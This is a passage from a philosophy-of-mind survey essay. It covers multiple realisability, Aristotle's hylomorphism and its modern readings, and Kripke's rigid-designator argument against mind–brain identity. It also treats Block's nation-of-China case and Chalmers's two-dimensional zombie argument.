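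### How neuroscientists group brain areas

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a more general objection in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). They pointed out that neuroscientists already classify brain areas across species, partly by what the areas do. Korbinian Brodmann, who made an influential map of the brain's areas in the early twentieth century, compared several species, and much of what scientists know about human vision comes from monkeys. The success of this research would be hard to explain if vision worked differently in each species.

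Bechtel and Mundale thought that multiple realisation seems common because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. A philosopher may say that a human and an octopus are both hungry, although they want different food and look for it in different ways, but then treat small differences between brains as differences in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that we should use the same level of detail for both, and claimed that when we do, the same types of mental state go with the same types of brain state across species.

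This is a fair criticism of careless comparisons, but a match is easy to find if we can make both descriptions as coarse as we like. Suppose "visual area" partly means an area that processes signals from the eyes. Then we would expect animals that see to have visual areas, and so would a functionalist. The areas support the identity theory only if they have something physical in common besides what they do.

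Monkeys and humans share many physical features, but they inherited these from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved separately rather than from inherited similarities, because separately evolved traits show whether nature can produce the same capacity in different ways. Shapiro made a similar criticism in 2008, though he shares Bechtel and Mundale's doubt that multiple realisation is common.

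Octopus eyes are a case of this kind. Mark Couch points out that, although their structure is similar to ours, they have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. But they also respond to different light and at different speeds. As with the ferrets, the realisers differ and so does what they do, and it is difficult to decide how much difference is compatible with having the same capacity.

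In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) extend the comparison to consciousness in different animals. They argue for a constrained form of multiple realisability, against the older view that a mental state could have an almost unlimited variety of realisers. Their position is close to Block's suggestion that the laws of nature and evolution limit how a mind can work.

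### A more modest identity theory

Polger and Shapiro expect that some psychological kinds are identical with neural kinds and that others have several realisers. Some may be identical with a neural kind that itself has several molecular realisers. They call this picture messy, but think it fits the evidence better than a general claim for either identity or multiple realisation.

Umut Baysan objects that Polger and Shapiro have changed the terms of the debate by asking functionalists to defend a claim about all psychological states, while they themselves need only some identities. Polger and Shapiro do set themselves a harder task than that, since they aim to show that the best overall account of psychology and neuroscience makes substantial use of identities. But as Ronald Endicott pointed out, their book gives few if any examples of particular mental states identical with particular brain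 states. Their theory, unlike the one Putnam attacked, would not be refuted by one clear case of multiple realisation, and they haven't specified how many cases would refute it.

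## Aristotle on capacities and their matter

Most philosophers who argue about multiple realisation describe a mental state and a bodily state separately, then ask how well they match. Aristotle, who wrote *De Anima* ("On the Soul") in the fourth century BC, worked instead with form and matter. Some modern readers think he was an early functionalist. Others think he never separated mind from body, and so did not face the question of how they match.

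### Form, matter and the soul

A bronze statue of Hermes has bronze as its matter and the shape of Hermes as its form. Form can also be an arrangement or a capacity. Cohen (1992), in *Hylomorphism and Functionalism*, gives Aristotle's other examples: a house is bricks and boards put together in a certain way, and an axe is iron that has the capacity to chop. Scholars call this account hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form.

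Aristotle thought that the soul is the form of a living body. He used "soul" to mean whatever makes a living thing alive, so plants have souls too. A plant can feed, grow and reproduce, an animal can also perceive, and a human being can also think. Having a soul means having such capacities, not containing an extra object. He called the soul a "first actuality" because a living thing has these capacities even when it isn't using them, as when it is asleep.

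Aristotle said that we needn't ask whether soul and body are one, any more than we ask whether wax and its shape are one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) takes him to be deflating the question, not claiming that soul and body are identical. The wax could lose its shape and still exist, so the two are distinct, but the shape can't exist without any wax. He therefore rejected Plato's view that the soul can exist apart from the body, though he left open a possible exception for the intellect.

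Aristotle's comparison of body and soul to wax and its shape is a good answer to someone who thinks the soul must be a separate thing, but it doesn't explain why certain matter goes with a certain capacity. We can see why a ball of wax rolls, but it is harder to see why a bodily process should be an emotion.

### Two definitions of anger

Aristotle imagined two people defining anger. The natural scientist calls it a boiling of the blood around the heart, and the philosopher calls it a desire for retaliation. In Aristotle's view, the scientist has given the matter and the philosopher the form, and a proper definition needs both. The physiology is wrong, but we can replace the boiling blood with whatever really happens in an angry person's body.

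Caston, in *Aristotle's Psychology*, suggests that Aristotle accepted a kind of token identity and rejected type identity. On this reading, a particular episode of anger is both a desire for reprisal and a boiling of the blood, but what it is to desire reprisal differs from what it is for blood to boil. Many modern physicalists would agree, though they would give a more accurate account of the physiology. Scholars disagree about whether anger could have had different matter, and whether perception has matter in the way that anger does.

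### The functionalist reading

Hilary Putnam described his functionalism as substantially the same as Aristotle's view, and Martha Nussbaum defended a similar interpretation. On their reading, form is organisation, and the same form could occur in different matter.

Cohen collects the evidence for this. Aristotle wrote that even if every circle anyone had ever seen were bronze, bronze would still not be part of what a circle is. He then asked whether flesh and bones are part of what a human being is, and seems to have answered that they aren't, though the passage is obscure. He also thought that animals with flesh feel things through it, while other animals use a different part for the same job, which would be a case of multiple realisation.

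Aristotle thought that only some kinds of matter could support a given capacity. A saw has to be made of something like iron, because it couldn't cut otherwise. Similarly, a soul is a capacity for certain activities, and it needs a body that can perform them. This is close to Ned Block's suggestion that the laws of nature limit what a mind can be made of.

If the functionalists are right, Aristotle could explain why anger goes with hot blood by showing how hot blood makes a person hit back. But he would then have the same difficulty as Lewis and Kim in explaining how anger feels.

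Caston thinks that Aristotle shared some of the functionalists' insights but wasn't strictly a functionalist. Aristotle's definition of anger keeps a mental term, "desire", and names the matter, blood, whereas the definitions that Lewis's method gives do neither.

Cohen defends the functionalist reading against its best-known critic, Myles Burnyeat, but doubts that it can accommodate everything Aristotle says about form. Aristotle often writes that the soul makes things happen in the body, which is an odd thing to say of an organisation. It might be only a manner of speaking, as when we say a program "tells" a computer what to do, although a program is just a set of rules. Cohen suspects that Aristotle meant more than this. Koons (2014) also thinks that Aristotle clearly meant more than an arrangement by the form of the body, and defends an openly anti-materialist version of hylomorphism.

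### Burnyeat on seeing red

Aristotle said that a sense receives the form of an object without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without any of the gold. Sorabji, in *Body and Soul in Aristotle* (1974), understood this literally. On his reading, when someone looks at a tomato, the jelly in her eye turns red. A functionalist can say that this reddening is only the matter of seeing red, and that other creatures might see red through some other material change.

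Burnyeat (1992), in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, replied that no modern functionalist could share Aristotle's conception of matter. He developed his account of perception in *De Anima II 5* (2002). When a fire warms a cold room, heat replaces the cold, but when a woman sees red, nothing in her eye is replaced, because she is using a capacity that she keeps. For her eye to "become red" in Aristotle's sense is just for her to become aware of red. Her eye has to be transparent, but that is a standing condition, not something that happens when she sees. So on Burnyeat's reading, perception, unlike anger, has no underlying bodily process.

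On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle doesn't have to explain why a certain bodily process goes with seeing red, because no bodily process does. Animals are made of matter that is capable of awareness, and this needs no explanation in terms of anything more basic. But Burnyeat thinks the view belongs to a physics that is "irretrievably dead and gone", and that we can't use it against Descartes's dualism today.

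Cohen points out that even if seeing red isn't the same thing as a bodily process, as the argument concludes, it may still require one. He also thinks that Burnyeat makes some of Aristotle's explanations circular. Aristotle noticed that an impression of red can linger after the red object has gone, and explained this by saying that what sees is "in a way coloured". If the eye really is still red, that explains the lingering impression. But if being coloured just means being aware of red, Aristotle is saying that we go on being aware of red because we go on being aware of red.

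Burnyeat later conceded that the chapter he was discussing doesn't rule out an underlying process. But he argues that Aristotle wrote about perception at greater length than anything else in *De Anima* and never mentioned one.

### A bodily change without a red eye

In *The Spirit and the Letter*, Caston (2005) argues that Sorabji and Burnyeat are both wrong. He thinks Aristotle held that a bodily change always accompanies perception, but that the organ needn't take on the perceived quality. Aristotle thought that an object's colour depends on a proportion of white to black. Suppose a colour is three parts white to two parts black. Something in the eye might come to have another pair of opposites in the same ratio, without turning that colour.

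Caston also believes, with some qualifications, that for Aristotle the mental supervenes on the bodily without being reducible to it. Other scholars, including David Charles in 1984, have defended similar readings. Such readings make Aristotle's position look respectable today, but supervenience alone doesn't explain why a certain ratio in the eye goes with seeing a certain colour. Caston classes Aristotle, like Broad, as an emergentist.

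### Charles's inextricable capacities

Charles later tried to dissolve the mind–body problem in his book *The Undivided Self*. In the chapter *Taste and Smell* (2021), he blames the problem on two assumptions that he thinks most philosophers since Descartes have shared. One is that perceiving involves something purely psychological, such as an awareness that we can define without mentioning the perceiver's body. The other is that everything else involved is either purely physical or some combination of the purely psychological and the purely physical. Supervenience counts as such a combination, so Charles now rejects that approach as well.

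Charles thinks that Aristotle accepted neither assumption. Anger is a single process, a hot desire for revenge, and both its mental and its bodily character belong to its definition. We can't say what kind of desire it is without mentioning the heat, or what kind of heat it is without mentioning revenge, so it isn't a desire with some heat added. Charles calls such processes, and the capacities for them, "inextricably psycho-physical".

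Part of his evidence is that Aristotle thought the condition of the body affects the emotion itself. Nobody would be angry without a suitable bodily condition, and a different condition would mean a different emotion. This is suggestive, but a functionalist or a dualist could also accept that the state of our bodies affects what we feel.

Burnyeat's work on perception is an obstacle for Charles, because it suggests that perceiving is not a bodily process. Charles takes Burnyeat to infer that, if perceiving isn't an ordinary change like warming, it must be a change only in how the perceiver is related to something else, as when a man becomes an uncle. Charles replies that there is a third possibility. Putting the roof on a house completes it, and Aristotle didn't count this as replacing one quality with its opposite. But it is a change in the house itself, and it involves tiles. Perceiving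 could likewise be the use of a capacity and still involve the body essentially.

This answers an argument that perceiving can't be bodily. It doesn't show that we must mention the body to define it, and for that Charles relies on a causal argument. Reece, in a review of *The Undivided Self*, explains how it works. In simplified form, for desire:

1. A desire, because of what it is, causes movements of the body.
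2. If something causes an essentially material effect because of what it is, then it is itself essentially material.
3. So a desire is essentially material.

Charles's example is a builder's skill. It produces houses out of things like bricks and wood, so he thinks we can't say what the skill is without mentioning such materials.

The argument resembles Papineau's, but its conclusion is that desires are inextricably psycho-physical, not that they are physical states. It also offers a way around Kim's exclusion argument. If the thirsty woman's reaching for the glass has a single psycho-physical cause, there is no separate brain state to make her thirst redundant. The weak point is the second premise. A dualist who thinks that an immaterial mind moves the body will deny it, and the example of the builder's skill won't persuade him, since the things we mention in describing a skill may only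 indicate its purpose.

### Reece's objection about the intellect

Reece admires the book but thinks Aristotle's remarks about theoretical thinking threaten this argument. Aristotle said the intellect has no bodily organ, and many readers have concluded that it is purely psychological. Charles is reluctant to call it inextricable from matter.

Theorising regularly brings a distinctive pleasure, which Charles would presumably regard as partly bodily. If theorising causes this pleasure because of what theorising is, and theorising isn't essentially material, then the second premise is false. Charles could say that some other kind of necessity connects theorising to the pleasure, but he told his opponents that other kinds of necessity don't explain such connections.

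Charles might be able to use Aristotle's own suggestion that if the intellect always needs mental images, which require a body, then even the intellect can't exist apart from the body. But this would show only that thinking requires a body, which is a weaker claim than that the body is part of the definition of thinking. Cohen made the same kind of distinction against Burnyeat.

The objection has limited force against what Charles says about thirst or pain, and Reece accepts that Charles's more specific arguments about desire and perception might survive it. It is a more serious problem for the claim that the problem began with Descartes. Reece points out that readers found a purely psychological intellect in Aristotle many centuries before Descartes was born, so we can't dismiss the idea of such an intellect as a modern mistake.

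### Whether any pairing is left to explain

In the example with four arrangements and three capacities, we listed the arrangements in one column and the capacities in another. If Charles is right about hunger, we can't fill in the two columns separately, because the entry in the first column must already be a hunger kind of process. It then makes no sense to ask why that process goes with hunger and not with an itch.

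Charles's view goes further than the identity theory. An identity theorist thinks that we have two independent ways of describing a single state. Because the descriptions are independent, Levine can ask how one state fits both. Charles denies that either description is complete without the other.

But a neuroscientist can still fill in the first column without mentioning hunger, by recording which cells are active and how fast they fire. Charles allows that purely physical processes may be necessary background conditions for anger, though he denies that they are part of what anger is. We can then ask why these conditions accompany anger and not fear.

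He could answer that the neuroscientist has described the process incompletely, as someone might list the positions and weights of some tiles without mentioning that they form a roof. Nobody finds it mysterious that the tiles and the roof go together. But anyone with the list could work out that the tiles would keep the rain off, whereas we can't work out from a list of active cells that a creature feels hungry. So the question changes from why two things go together to why something that fits the list feels like anything.

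Cohen describes a similar difficulty for hylomorphism in general. Aristotle held that a dead eye is an eye in name only, and that the same goes for a dead body. John Ackrill objected that if a body must be alive to be a body, it can't be matter that merely happens to have life. Cohen follows Bernard Williams in using "BODY" for whatever is there both before and after death. He thinks the BODY consists of ordinary matter, and that a hylomorphist who has avoided the mind–body problem may find the relation between the body and the BODY just as hard to explain. Even if we define a living body as essentially alive, we can still ask why the BODY is alive now and won't be later.

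Charles's view is more attractive when we start from the mental side. Thirst feels like a dryness in the mouth and throat, and it is hard to say what that feeling would be without mentioning a body. But the definition would then mention the throat and not the subfornical organ, whose activity nobody feels. Someone could agree that thirst is a felt dryness of the throat and still wonder why it goes with activity in certain brain cells. Aristotle's definition of anger seems to avoid this problem, because an angry man can feel hot and the heat in the definition can seem to be the heat he feels.

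It is also hard to say how much about matter a definition should include. If hunger is by definition a process in a nervous system like ours, then an octopus is never hungry. Reece reports that Charles distinguishes matter "as a principle of form" from matter that takes up space, and thinks that a form refers only to the first kind. That may allow Charles to say that hunger requires suitable matter without specifying which matter is suitable. But functionalists can also accept that hunger requires suitable matter, and a definition that includes only this requirement doesn't explain why arrangement 3 brings hunger.

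## Whether mind and matter can be conceived apart, and what follows

We can apparently imagine a creature whose brain cells are active just as ours are but who feels nothing. Descartes used a similar thought to argue for dualism, saying that the mind could exist without the body and so must be distinct from it. Place and Smart replied to this kind of argument that we can also imagine that lightning isn't electrical, so what we can imagine shows only that two expressions differ in meaning. Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity* that this reply is not enough. If pain is a brain state, then neither could exist without the other, so an identity theorist has to explain why it seems that they could.

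### Rigid designators

Benjamin Franklin was the first Postmaster General of the United States and invented bifocals. There could have been a first Postmaster General even if nobody had invented bifocals, so it is a contingent truth that the first Postmaster General was the inventor of bifocals. Kripke thought many identity theorists had this sort of case in mind when they said that pain is a brain state but might not have been.

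The description "the inventor of bifocals" picks out whoever invented them, and that might have been someone else. The name "Benjamin Franklin" picks out the same man in every possible world where he exists, including worlds where he never invents anything. Kripke calls terms that work like this name rigid designators. In *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, Soames (2015) tests whether a term *n* is rigid by asking whether the thing that is actually *n* could have existed without being *n*, and whether anything else could have been *n*. If neither is possible, the term is rigid. Franklin could have existed without being the inventor of bifocals, so the description isn't rigid.

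Words for kinds and properties can be rigid too. "Blue" picks out the same colour in every possible world, but "the colour of a cloudless sky at noon" doesn't, because the sky might have been green.

If two rigid designators pick out the same thing in our world, they pick out the same thing in every other world where it exists. So a true identity between them is necessary, even if it took research to discover it. "Heat" and "the motion of molecules" both seem to be rigid, and Kripke thought the same of "pain" and "the firing of C-fibres". (He admitted that he knew almost nothing about C-fibres, and said that any rigid term for the right brain state would do instead.)

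### Kripke's argument about pain

We can set out his argument in six steps:

1. "Pain" and "the firing of C-fibres" are rigid designators.
2. So if pain is the firing of C-fibres, it is necessarily so, and neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without pain, and for someone to be in pain without C-fibres.
4. We should take this to be a real possibility unless we can explain the appearance away.
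5. We can't explain it away as we do in the case of heat.
6. So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. It also seems that heat might not have been the motion of molecules. Kripke thought that people who say this are describing a real possibility inaccurately. There could have been creatures who got the sensation we call the feeling of heat from something else, such as a kind of light. They might have called it "heat", but it would only have felt the same, not been heat. Molecules could also have moved about on a planet where nobody felt warm, and the planet would still have been hot.

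This explanation works because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat, but we can't separate pain from the feeling of pain in the same way. If we imagine a creature that has no C-fibres but is in a state that feels just like pain, we are imagining a creature in pain, not one that mistakes some other state for pain. And if we imagine someone whose C-fibres are firing but who feels no pain, she has no pain that we have overlooked.

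Kripke also put this in terms of what God would have to do. To make heat, God need only set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel the heat is a further task, but the heat exists without them. To make C-fibres fire, God need only make creatures with working C-fibres. It seems that God must do something more to make the creatures feel this as pain, rather than as a tickle, warmth or nothing. If there is something more to do, the pain and the firing are two things. In the example with four arrangements and three capacities, this further task would be choosing one of the 81 assignments after making all the arrangements.

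Kripke thought that token identity faced a similar problem. Suppose someone says that Jones's pain at six o'clock was a certain brain state, and that this state was a pain only because of what caused it and what it caused. Those causes and effects might have been different, so the very pain Jones felt could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state. Kripke found it absurd that a pain could have existed without being a pain, in the way that Franklin could have existed without being an inventor.

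The usual analogies with heat and water don't help the identity theorist, but Kripke said this doesn't prove that nothing else could.

Soames doubts that heat and pain differ in the way Kripke needs. A woman who warms herself by a fire feels the heat directly, rather than first noticing a sensation and then using "heat" for whatever caused it. Soames likewise identifies his dog Lilly by looking at her. He can conceive of Lilly turning out not to be an animal, although she couldn't have been anything else, and he thinks that in doing so he is thinking about Lilly herself and not about a robot that looks like her. He needs evidence to rule the idea out even though it is impossible.

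If this is right, we never needed to find a real possibility behind the thought that heat might not have been molecular motion. So the fact that we can't find one in the case of pain and a brain state doesn't count against their identity. But Soames's objection only removes a reason for rejecting the identity. Anyone who wants to accept the identity still needs a reason to, such as the causal argument.

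### Whether something else could have played the role

By the time Levine wrote about Kripke's argument in 1983, most materialists were functionalists, who could reply that they had never identified pain with the firing of C-fibres. If pain is a state with a certain causal role, we can conceive of pain without C-fibres because something else could play that role. We can also conceive of C-fibres firing without pain, for example in a dish, where they aren't connected to anything and so don't play that role. On this view, our intuitions about what is possible are correct, but they are evidence only against identifying pain with one particular material.

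Lewis needed a different reply, because he did think that pain was a brain state in humans. He denied that "pain" is rigid. In his view, it means whichever state plays a certain role, and that state may vary from world to world, as the winning number varies from week to week. Farkas reports in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* that Armstrong also thought Kripke's argument worked only for rigid designators and so didn't affect his own theory.

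Pelman, in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, quotes Lewis's argument that "pain" isn't rigid. Lewis imagines an occasion when you were in severe pain, and calls the state that played the role of pain C. He then imagines a situation as similar as possible, except that another state, D, played the role. He thought you couldn't tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly picked out C, you wouldn't be in pain in the second situation, and you could easily tell the two apart, because the difference between severe pain and no pain is very easy to notice.

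Pelman replies that Kripke wouldn't have to say you weren't in pain. For Kripke, feeling like pain makes a state the kind of state it is. So if D feels just like C, then C and D are the same kind of state, and "pain" can rigidly pick out that kind in both situations. For Lewis, C and D are different kinds of state, and "pain" applies to each because each plays the role. Both philosophers therefore use "pain" for all and only the states that feel like pain. Pelman concludes that we can't settle their dispute by asking whether the word is rigid.

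This seems right, but Lewis's half of the result depends on his assumption that feeling like pain is the same thing as playing the role of pain. Someone who rejects it will say that Lewis calls some states "pain" that don't hurt.

### The nation of China

Levine thought the functionalists' reply only postpones the problem. If they complete their description of the role of pain, and call being in a state with that role "being in state F", they are committed to another identity, that being in pain is being in state F. This identity must also be necessary if it is true, and it too seems possibly false. Levine's evidence was a case from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), in which the nation of China takes the place of a brain.

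Block starts with a smaller case, a body that looks like yours from outside but has a group of little men in its head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the current state of the system. Each man has one simple task, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to "M" when the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on. Together they carry out every line of a machine table that describes you. The table for a thirsty animal with two states would need only four men.

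Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, which he put at a billion. Each person has a two-way radio, and satellites display the letters where everyone can see them. For an hour, the nation controls the artificial body the way your brain controls your body. This system has your functional organisation, so according to functionalism it is in pain whenever you would be. But it is hard to believe that the nation, as distinct from the people in it, feels anything. Block called this the absent qualia argument, and he claimed only that it raises a doubt.

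He answered several objections. The nation would work very slowly, but intelligent creatures might also be so slow that we could follow their conversation only with time-lapse photography. An hour might seem too short for the nation to share your organisation, which includes how you would react to a week of boredom. But an organisation depends on what a system would do in various conditions, so the nation can have the same one for an hour without being in all of them.

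Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that no part of a creature in pain should have the right organisation by itself. Block replied with an example in which tiny people in tiny spaceships imitate our elementary particles so well that their fleets behave just like carbon and oxygen. If you ate and breathed these substances for a few years, your body would come to consist mostly of spaceships. Block saw no reason to think that you would stop feeling pain. So the fact that the nation has people as parts can't by itself explain why we doubt that it feels anything.

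A more difficult objection is that a brain doesn't look like a seat of feeling either. Block admitted that if we had to judge by intuition alone, grey jelly would seem no more promising than a crowd of little men. But each of us knows that he has feelings, and we have discovered that we have brains, so we know that brains can produce feelings. We have no such knowledge about the nation of China. Its screams wouldn't be good evidence of feeling, since we would already know that it screams because someone designed it to imitate us.

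This answer makes Block's case weaker than Kripke's in one way. Block argues that functionalism implies something very hard to believe, which we have no independent reason to accept. He doesn't claim to see that the nation would feel nothing. A functionalist who has an independent reason, such as the theory's success elsewhere, may decide to accept the implication. Block also thought his doubt was a weaker objection to a functionalism that takes its roles from scientific psychology than to one like Lewis's, which takes them from common sense, because a system could behave as you do without processing information as you do.

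Some functionalists responded that the right organisation makes a creature conscious, but its material determines what its experiences are like. Two people with the same organisation might then have different colour experiences when looking at a ripe apple, with one seeing the colour that the other sees when looking at a cucumber. Levine pointed out that these functionalists are again identifying a feeling with a physical state, so Kripke's original argument applies to them.

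### Lewis's refusal to separate pain from its feel

Lewis thought that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels, so he didn't accept that a state could play the role of pain, in the sense his theory requires, and still leave open whether it hurts. He compared the objection that he had left out the feeling to the idea that someone could work out whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. On his view, we should say that a state's role has no bearing on how it feels only if we have independent reasons to think that its role has no bearing on whether it is pain.

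The reply is consistent, and it challenges anyone who says that functionalists have forgotten about feelings. But it doesn't show that his theory of pain is correct. If the theory is wrong about what makes a state pain, as Block's cases are meant to show, it is also wrong about how that state feels.

Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who lives in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact, but doesn't know what it is like to see red. If Mary learns a new fact when she leaves the room, then some possibilities agree in every respect known to physics but differ in some other way. Lewis said that to grant this "would be defeat". He held that she gains abilities rather than learning a new fact, as someone does on first tasting Vegemite.

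To make this more plausible, Lewis described a machine with two functions. It stores and reasons about any information we give it, and it also makes a template of each pattern we show it, which it uses to recognise the pattern again. If we gave the machine a complete description of a pattern it had never been shown, it would have no template, but it wouldn't be missing any information about the pattern. Lewis suggested that we may be rather like this machine. The comparison shows how someone could know everything and still lack an ability, but it doesn't settle whether Mary lacks only an ability, which is what Jackson and Lewis disagreed about.

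### Zombies

We can also imagine a creature that shares everything physical about you, whereas the nation shares only your organisation, but that has no experiences. Philosophers call such a duplicate of a conscious being a zombie. Your zombie twin drinks when its blood becomes concentrated and says that its throat feels dry, but it feels nothing.

Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* starts with a simple argument about such creatures. Let P be a complete description of the world in the language of physics, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. The symbol "¬" means "not".

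1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P & ¬Q is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Few philosophers reject the third premise. If everything physical could have been as it is without anyone being conscious, then consciousness is something in addition to the physical facts. Kripke would say that God had more work to do after fixing the physical facts. The second premise is harder to defend because it seems to have counterexamples.

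Some proposed counterexamples to the inference from conceivability to possibility come from mathematics. A person can entertain both Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and its denial without being confused, but one of them is impossible. Chalmers replies that this is only conceivability at first sight. He calls a claim ideally conceivable if even a perfect reasoner couldn't rule it out by reasoning alone, and there is no reason to think that the conjecture and its denial both pass that test.

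The other counterexamples come from Kripke. We can conceive of water not being H₂O, and pure reasoning can't rule this out, but it is impossible. To deal with these cases, Chalmers distinguishes two ways of thinking about a possible world.

### Two ways of considering a world

If we discovered that every chemist so far had made a mistake, and that the clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers and seas was some other substance, XYZ, we should say that water isn't H₂O. But if the chemists are right about our world, a world with XYZ in its rivers and seas is only a way things might have been. We should then say that such a world contains no water, only something that looks and tastes like it.

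So the thought that water isn't H₂O corresponds to a real possibility, even though "water is not H₂O" is the wrong description of it. Chalmers argues that all of Kripke's examples work this way. He therefore replaces the simple link between conceivability and possibility with a more careful one. On his view, if a claim is ideally conceivable, then some possible world would make the claim true if that world turned out to be ours.

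For consciousness, the two ways of considering a world seem to give the same answer.

| Claim and imagined world | If our own world turned out to be like this | As a way our world might have been |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is not H₂O", in a world with XYZ in the rivers | True | False |
| "Nobody is conscious", in a world where nobody feels anything | True | True |

The reason is the one Kripke gave about pain. Although something can look like water without being water, anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness.

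Physical words may be less straightforward. Physicists tell us what mass does, such as making things harder to accelerate, but not what property of a thing has this effect. Another property might have played the same role, in which case a world could fit our physics exactly but have that property in place of mass. If zombies exist only in worlds of that kind, their possibility doesn't show that *our* physical properties could exist without consciousness.

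Someone who takes this way out must think that consciousness depends on the hidden nature of matter, and not only on what matter does. Chalmers calls the view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who thought that physics reveals only the relations between things. The hidden properties might themselves be experiences, or they might add up to experiences when matter has the right organisation. Chalmers's full argument allows for this:

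1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If so, there is a possible world such that P & ¬Q would be true if that world turned out to be our own.
3. If there is such a world, then either P could have been true without Q, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P could have been true without Q, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers says that Russellian monism may count as a form of physicalism, but one that many physicalists would dislike. His conclusion is therefore a little weaker than dualism.

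### Whether zombies are conceivable

For capacities that we define by what a creature does, the argument fails at its first premise. We can't conceive of an exact physical duplicate of a glass of water, under the same laws of physics, that isn't liquid, because its molecules would slide past each other and it would take the shape of the glass, and being liquid involves nothing more. Nor can we conceive of such a duplicate of a person that lacks the person's capacity to find water when short of it, or to avoid obstacles on a bicycle. If remembering where the tap is means being able to use what one has learned to get there, a zombie remembers it too. Chalmers's zombies even make judgements, if we define judgements by their function.

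An analytic functionalist, who thinks all mental words get their meanings from causal roles, will say the same about consciousness. If being conscious means having states that work in a certain way, a zombie is conscious by definition, and anyone who seems to conceive of one is confused. Chalmers thinks there are good reasons to reject this account of the word, and most people who try to imagine a zombie don't feel they are contradicting themselves. Still, someone who accepts the account can deny the first premise without adding any special fact about experience, and Lewis was willing to do so.

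Other philosophers think that zombies only seem conceivable. The denial of a complicated theorem can seem coherent until someone finds the proof, and perhaps future scientists will find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Chalmers answers that physics describes structure and change, and that we can deduce only more structure and change from such descriptions. We could deduce experience only if our concept of experience were about structure or function, as analytic functionalists claim. Quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds by explaining how atoms behave, so its success isn't a precedent for explaining a feeling.

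John Perry objected that only someone who already believes that consciousness does nothing will find zombies conceivable. On his view, if thirst makes the woman's arm move, removing the thirst would stop the arm. But a dualist who thinks that thirst moves her arm can conceive of a world where the arm moves in the same way with a different cause or none, since such a world would be very odd but not contradictory.

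Another oddity is that a zombie philosopher would write books about the mystery of consciousness. Balog argued in 1999 that zombies could offer Chalmers's own argument against materialism. Materialism would be true in their world, so their argument must fail, and she inferred that Chalmers's fails too. Chalmers replies that the argument relies on a further premise, that someone is conscious, which is true in our world but not in theirs.

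Even if these puzzles about zombies were serious, the conceivability argument wouldn't depend on zombies. It would be enough to conceive of a physical duplicate of you who, for a moment, sees a slightly different shade than you do at one point in the background.

How easily we can conceive of such changes seems to depend on the experience. Farkas points out that pain feels unpleasant, and that this explains why people avoid what causes it. How pain feels naturally fits what it does, even if it has no such fit with C-fibres. It is easier to imagine swapping the looks of red and green than a state that feels exactly like agony and makes people seek more of it. If how hunger feels also fits what it does, that would help explain why a state that makes a creature eat feels like hunger and not like an itch.

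Farkas thinks this narrows the explanatory gap but probably doesn't close it. We could still ask why the state feels like anything, or why a certain process brings exactly this shade of red and not a slightly darker one. She also explains the role by the feeling, so a functionalist, who wants to explain the feeling by the role, can't simply adopt her account.

### Conceivable but impossible

Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Speaks (2018), in *The two-dimensionalist argument against type B materialism*, explains the appeal of this position. Everyone agrees that we can conceive of water that isn't H₂O and heat that isn't molecular motion, although neither is possible, so it may seem that materialists can say the same about a physical world without consciousness.

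Chalmers answers that in those other cases, some possible world would make the claim true if it turned out to be ours. If zombies are conceivable but impossible in the materialist's sense, and Russellian monism is false, there is no such world for them. The link between the physical facts and consciousness would then be what he calls a strong necessity. He compares it with the view that God exists in every possible world, although nobody could prove God's existence by reasoning alone. On that view, we can conceive of a world without God, but no possible world matches what we conceive. Chalmers knows of no clear examples of strong necessities, and thinks we shouldn't accept one just to save materialism.

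A materialist can reply that if pain is a brain state, there is only one thing, which can't exist without itself, so he isn't adding a mysterious link between two things. This position is better than accepting a brute necessary connection, as Moore did between goodness and other properties. But the reply assumes the identity, and Chalmers asks why this identity, unlike the others that scientists have discovered, should leave us able to conceive of a situation that no possible world contains.

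Some philosophers have suggested that the word "consciousness" has a conditional meaning. It refers to nonphysical experiences if our world contains them, and otherwise to something physical. David Braddon-Mitchell, who defends a version of this view, thinks that when we seem to conceive of a zombie, we are really conceiving that dualism might be true, in which case zombies would be possible. One reason to agree with him is that if an oracle told us the world was purely physical, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been in pain. But Torin Alter replies that this may be only because we already know from experience that we have pains. If so, we aren't deducing consciousness from the physical facts, and zombies remain conceivable.

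Cutter argues in *The Inconceivability Argument* that we can't positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless, insentient atoms, and that this sort of inconceivability is a guide to falsity. His target is the claim that physical facts ground experience, so he doesn't have to begin with zombies. But failing to conceive how a claim could be true is weak evidence against it if the failure may be due to our ignorance or to the way we think. Cutter therefore needs to show that even an ideal reasoner would fail, and an opponent who attributes the failure to peculiarities of our concepts won't grant him that.

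### Special concepts of experience

Materialists who accept that zombies are conceivable would be in a stronger position if they could explain why. Many of them say the explanation lies in our concepts of experience, not in experience itself. Chalmers (2006) surveys the main versions of this idea in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*.

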